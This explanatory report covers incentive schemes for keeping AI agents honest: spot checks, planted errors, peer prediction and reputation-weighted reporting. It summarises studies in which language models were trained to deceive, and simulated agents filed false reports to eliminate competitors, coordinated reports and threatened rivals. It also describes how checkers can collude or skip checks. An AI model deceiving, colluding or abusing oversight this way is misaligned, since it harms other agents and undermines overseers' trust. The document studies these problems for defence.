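Language models may not respond to such incentives as the formulas predict. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) describes an experiment in which a GPT-4.1 trader submitted proposals with checkable claims to a risk manager that audited 30 per cent of them. When the trader gained 2 points for an approved bad trade and lost 1 if caught, the formula required audits to catch 67 per cent of lies to deter lying. Yet only 0.4 per cent of approved trades broke the limits. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, the share stayed below 1 per cent even without audits. The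 audits therefore can't explain most of the trader's good conduct. The formulas probably predict the companies' behaviour better, since each company decides how to instruct and train its agent.

### The verifier's dilemma

Spot checks cost money, and without a central auditor the agents have to do them. If penalties deter every rational agent from cheating, a checker can save money by reporting "no breach" without looking. But once nobody looks, cheating becomes profitable again, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that when checkers report only "success" or "fail", no payment rule can guarantee a stable outcome in which both sides are always honest.

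*opML* (2024) calculates when a checker stops checking. Let c be the cost of a check, R the reward for catching a cheat, and L the checker's loss if the cheat succeeds. Checking is unprofitable if the chance of cheating is below c/(R + L). Suppose B spends $1 to check D's log, earns $150 for finding a breach, and loses $50 from an undetected one. B then stops checking when fewer than one log in 200 contains a breach. Raising the reward lowers this threshold but never to zero, so D can always cheat rarely enough to make checking unprofitable.

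More checkers can make the problem worse. *Looking for Attention* (2025) notes that checkers may skip the work because they expect others to do it. PeerReview needs only one honest witness, but if each of D's six witnesses relies on the other five, nobody replays the log. The companies are more tempted to skip the work than the agents are, because the companies pay for the computing time.

### Planted errors and attention tests

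*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes TrueBit, a system that occasionally tells an agent to submit a wrong answer and pays it for doing so, to make sure that checkers have errors to find. The paper explains that paying agents to check gives them no reason to check carefully, and paying them only for errors they find gives them no reason to look if they expect none.

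If a check costs $1 and finding a planted breach earns $100, checking is profitable when more than 1 per cent of logs contain a planted breach, even if D never cheats. If all six witnesses check and split the reward, the threshold rises to 6 per cent.

Large rewards also attract agents that hope to find the planted errors without checking. D might tell B which breach is planted in return for half the reward. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of these errors the system's Achilles' heel and try to make their timing unpredictable. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) adds that if only certain known participants plant errors, checkers may inspect only those participants' work. Somebody also has to cover the deposits planters lose. The paper suggests hiding rewards that an agent can find only by searching properly, so that checkers would earn something even when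 all the work is correct.

The group can also test whether a checker did the work. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) proposes random challenges that a checker can answer only if it knows the result of the computation, and *Looking for Attention* proposes fining checkers that answer wrongly or late. B could guess that D's log contains no breach, but it couldn't guess the hash of every intermediate result from a replay. Such challenges work for checks that ordinary software can repeat exactly, but they wouldn't show whether B had thought carefully about an ambiguous consent form.

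### Paying for reports when nobody knows the truth

When nobody can verify afterwards whether a report was true, peer prediction can pay an agent according to how its reports compare with those of other agents. Suppose B and C each judge whether D's transfers complied with the consent rule. The table shows how often each pair of honest judgements occurs, using probabilities from an example in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016).

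| | C finds compliance | C finds a breach |
|---|---|---|
| B finds compliance | 40% | 15% |
| B finds a breach | 15% | 30% |

The simplest rule pays B and C $1 each whenever their reports agree. If C is honest, B does best by being honest too. For example, when B finds a breach, C also finds one 67 per cent of the time. But if both are honest, they each earn only 70 cents per case on average, while if both always report "compliant", they each earn $1 without having to read the forms.

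A rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh removes this advantage by subtracting the agreement expected between reports on unrelated cases. B earns $1 if its report on a shared case matches C's, but loses $1 if its report on a second case matches C's report on a third. The agents must not know which cases determine the reward and which determine the penalty. Honest reports on unrelated cases match with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5 per cent.

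| Strategy of both agents | Agreement on the same case | Agreement on different cases | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 70% | 50.5% | $0.195 |
| Always report "compliant" | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Toss separate coins | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Report a breach if the form is longer than a page, as half are | 100% | 50% | $0.50 |

An agent that always reports "compliant" earns nothing on average, even if the other agent is honest, because its reports match the other agent's as often on different cases as on the same case.

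The rule also helps when breaches are rare. Suppose B and C both find compliance in 90 per cent of cases, both find a breach in 2 per cent, and disagree in the rest. When B finds a breach, C finds one only a third of the time, so B would earn more by hiding it if agents were paid simply for agreeing. Subtracting chance agreement makes honest reporting more profitable again, but only by 3.3 cents per case. If reading a form costs 10 cents, the group has to multiply all payments by more than three to make the work worthwhile.

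With more than two possible answers, the rule can reward agents for blurring distinctions. For instance, agents who grade compliance from one to five may earn more by reporting every two as a one. Shnayder and colleagues developed a version that also rewards answers that tend to occur together, so agents earn no more by blurring distinctions than by reporting honestly.

### Collusion and shared errors

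In the last row of the payment table, B and C defeat the rule. Both look at the length of the form, which gives no information about consent, and they earn two and a half times as much as honest agents. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this weakness is general. When agents can coordinate on a shared signal that takes little effort to observe, no rule that relies only on their reports and requires no advance knowledge of how judgements are distributed can guarantee that honesty pays best.

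Agents can get the same advantage without colluding. If B and C run the same model and always read a form the same way, they earn 49.5 cents per case even when both are wrong. E, which runs a different model and agrees with them 70 per cent of the time, earns 19.5 cents for equally honest work. The rule would therefore give companies a reason to buy the same model, which would make shared blind spots more common.

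Shnayder and colleagues also assume that agents care only about the payments. If G can gain $1,000 by getting D expelled, a few cents for honesty won't change its report.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 study in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game and soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid better. Workers who had no incentive to tell the truth were more honest. According to Shnayder and colleagues, another study from the same year found no such problem, but it offered many possible answers, which made coordination harder.

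*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to language models, scoring each answer by how much it helped a small model predict another agent's answer. Training on these scores restored most of the accuracy that a model with 8 billion weights had lost when trained to deceive, although the scoring model had only 0.135 billion. The method was less reliable when several agents were deceptive. With four agents and a scoring model of 7 billion weights, a single deceptive agent scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three scored better. With a much smaller scoring model, honest agents still scored better when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities.

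If the group has some trustworthy answers, it may not need peer prediction. Gao and colleagues compared it with a simpler scheme that checks a random share of reports against a trusted evaluation and pays a fixed amount for the rest. Under this scheme, honesty is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. They proved that existing forms of peer prediction need more trusted evaluations than this scheme does to make honesty the best-paid outcome. The seven companies could use planted consent forms with known answers for these checks, if agents can't tell them from real ones.

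### Complaints from customers and rivals

A group can also base penalties on unverified complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated an online market in which AI merchants wrote product listings and the platform saw only how often customers complained. Even satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake, so the platform penalises only complaint rates above about 7.5 per cent, and the penalty grows with the excess. It is also up to 4.6 times as severe for a merchant with a top rating, on the assumption that customers scrutinise trusted merchants less and report fewer of their lies.

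The merchants invented fewer product features when doing so lost them sales, but only if a short note prompted them to reconsider their actions after their ratings fell. Describing the penalty in the instructions did not lead to the same self-correction. If an agent doesn't connect a fine with its false report, the fine may not change its behaviour.

In this simulation, false complaints came only from mistaken customers. Competitors may file them deliberately. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in three simulated environments:

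- **Social media.** Agents write advertisements, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourites. The rules forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
- **Chatbots.** Two agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules forbid harmful content and breaches of privacy.
- **Fishing.** Agents catch fish from a shared lake, whose stock collapses if they take too many. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

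Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, with 4 to 20 agents in the fishing environment and 16 to 64 in the others. Agents could report each other, and agents the system removed earned nothing more. Half the agents were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt produced some bad agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the environments or to reporting. They produced others with prompts that told agents to win at all costs, hinted at misusing reports, or explicitly told agents to misuse them.

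At first, the system immediately removed any agent that was reported. In the social media and chatbot environments, the specially trained bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than good agents did, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to eliminate competitors, and a few tried to organise joint reports or threatened rivals. In the fishing environment, the same bad agents reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt argue that the agents acted strategically, because removing someone who overfishes leaves more fish for the others, whereas an advertiser benefits from removing any competitor.

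Some of the reports that Ye and Steinhardt counted as false may have been true. They counted a report as false if their judge, gpt-5-mini, found no clear violation by the accused agent. The judge agreed with a more expensive one on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, and it missed violations more often than it found ones that hadn't happened.

### Five ways of handling reports

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

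1. **Naive** removes every agent that someone reports.
2. **Checked** asks a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to compare the accused agent's recent actions with the rules, and removes the agent only if the model confirms the report.
3. **Backfire** does the same but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
4. **RepVote** keeps a reliability score for each reporter. Each report adds the reporter's score to the suspicion against the accused, and the small model checks the accused only when the suspicion reaches a threshold. The result changes the scores of everyone who contributed.
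5. **EscRepVote** works like RepVote but lowers a reporter's score more steeply with each false report.

The table compares how quickly each mechanism removed rule-breakers and compliant agents. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Environment and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
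| Social media, trained | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, hinted | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Social media, explicit | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, trained | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hinted | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
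| Chatbots, explicit | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, trained | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing, hinted | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, explicit | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. In eight of them, it also used less of the small model's time than Checked did, because reports from discredited agents rarely triggered a check.

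Backfire performed best in five settings, all with agents whose prompts encouraged them to misuse reports. These agents file so many false reports that Backfire soon removes them. But Backfire punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a lie, and it removes truthful reporters when the small model wrongly rejects their reports. Among chatbots with specially trained bad agents, it did worse than chance. On social media with agents told only to win, it removed about as many rule-breakers as EscRepVote but roughly twice as many compliant agents.

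Small differences in the table mean little, because EscRepVote's score for specially trained agents on social media was 3.40 with four simulations per setting and 2.76 with eight.

### The escalating penalty

RepVote uses the Beta rule, but a newcomer starts as if it had already made two true reports and one false one. After v true and f false reports, its reliability is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

An agent with three true and three false reports has a reliability of 5/9, or 0.56, so it can keep considerable influence by mixing lies with true reports. Counting each false report three times lowers its reliability to 5/15, or 0.33. Even then, the reliability of an agent that lies half the time would level off at 0.25, no matter how many false reports it made.

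EscRepVote counts the first false report three times, the second six times and the third nine times. The total for f false reports is 3(1 + 2 + … + f) = 3f(f + 1)/2, so reliability becomes

(2 + v)/(3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2)

Three true and three false reports now give 5/24, or 0.21. The penalty grows with the square of the number of false reports, while credit for true ones grows only linearly, so an agent that lies at any constant rate will eventually lose all its influence.

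| Rule | Reliability after 3 true and 3 false reports | True reports needed to make up for 10 false ones | Most false reports possible among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.56 | 20 | 33 |
| False reports count three times | 0.33 | 60 | 14 |
| Escalating | 0.21 | 330 | 5 |

The last two columns assume that the agent wants to keep its reliability at or above a newcomer's 0.67, can't rejoin under a new name, and doesn't coordinate its reports with other liars.

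The same arithmetic lowers the reliability of honest agents that report often. If 2 per cent of an honest agent's reports are wrong, its reliability falls to 0.61 after 1,000 reports and 0.24 after 5,000. The simulations were too short to show this. A long-lived group would have to let old mistakes expire or penalise the error rate instead of the number of errors.

### What the reporters still depend on

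EscRepVote is only partly decentralised. The same small model judges every report that reaches the threshold, and a central system keeps the scores and removes agents. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could target the model directly, but they did not test such an attack.

The model would also discredit agents that correctly report unusual breaches it fails to recognise. If B is a newcomer and correctly reports three such breaches, its reliability falls from 0.67 to 0.10. B's company might then teach B to report only what the model is likely to confirm. The seven companies could replace the model with ordinary software that replays signed logs, but only for rules that such software can check.

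Penalties for false reports can also discourage true ones. If B's honest reports are wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the group checks 5 per cent of them and fines B $200 for each error it finds, B loses 50 cents per report on average. Without a reward, B is better off staying silent about D. Ye and Steinhardt suggest paying small bonuses for accurate reports or occasionally requiring an agent to review a randomly chosen peer. But if the group requires B to review D, B's easiest response is to report "compliant" without looking, so the group would still need planted breaches or spot checks.
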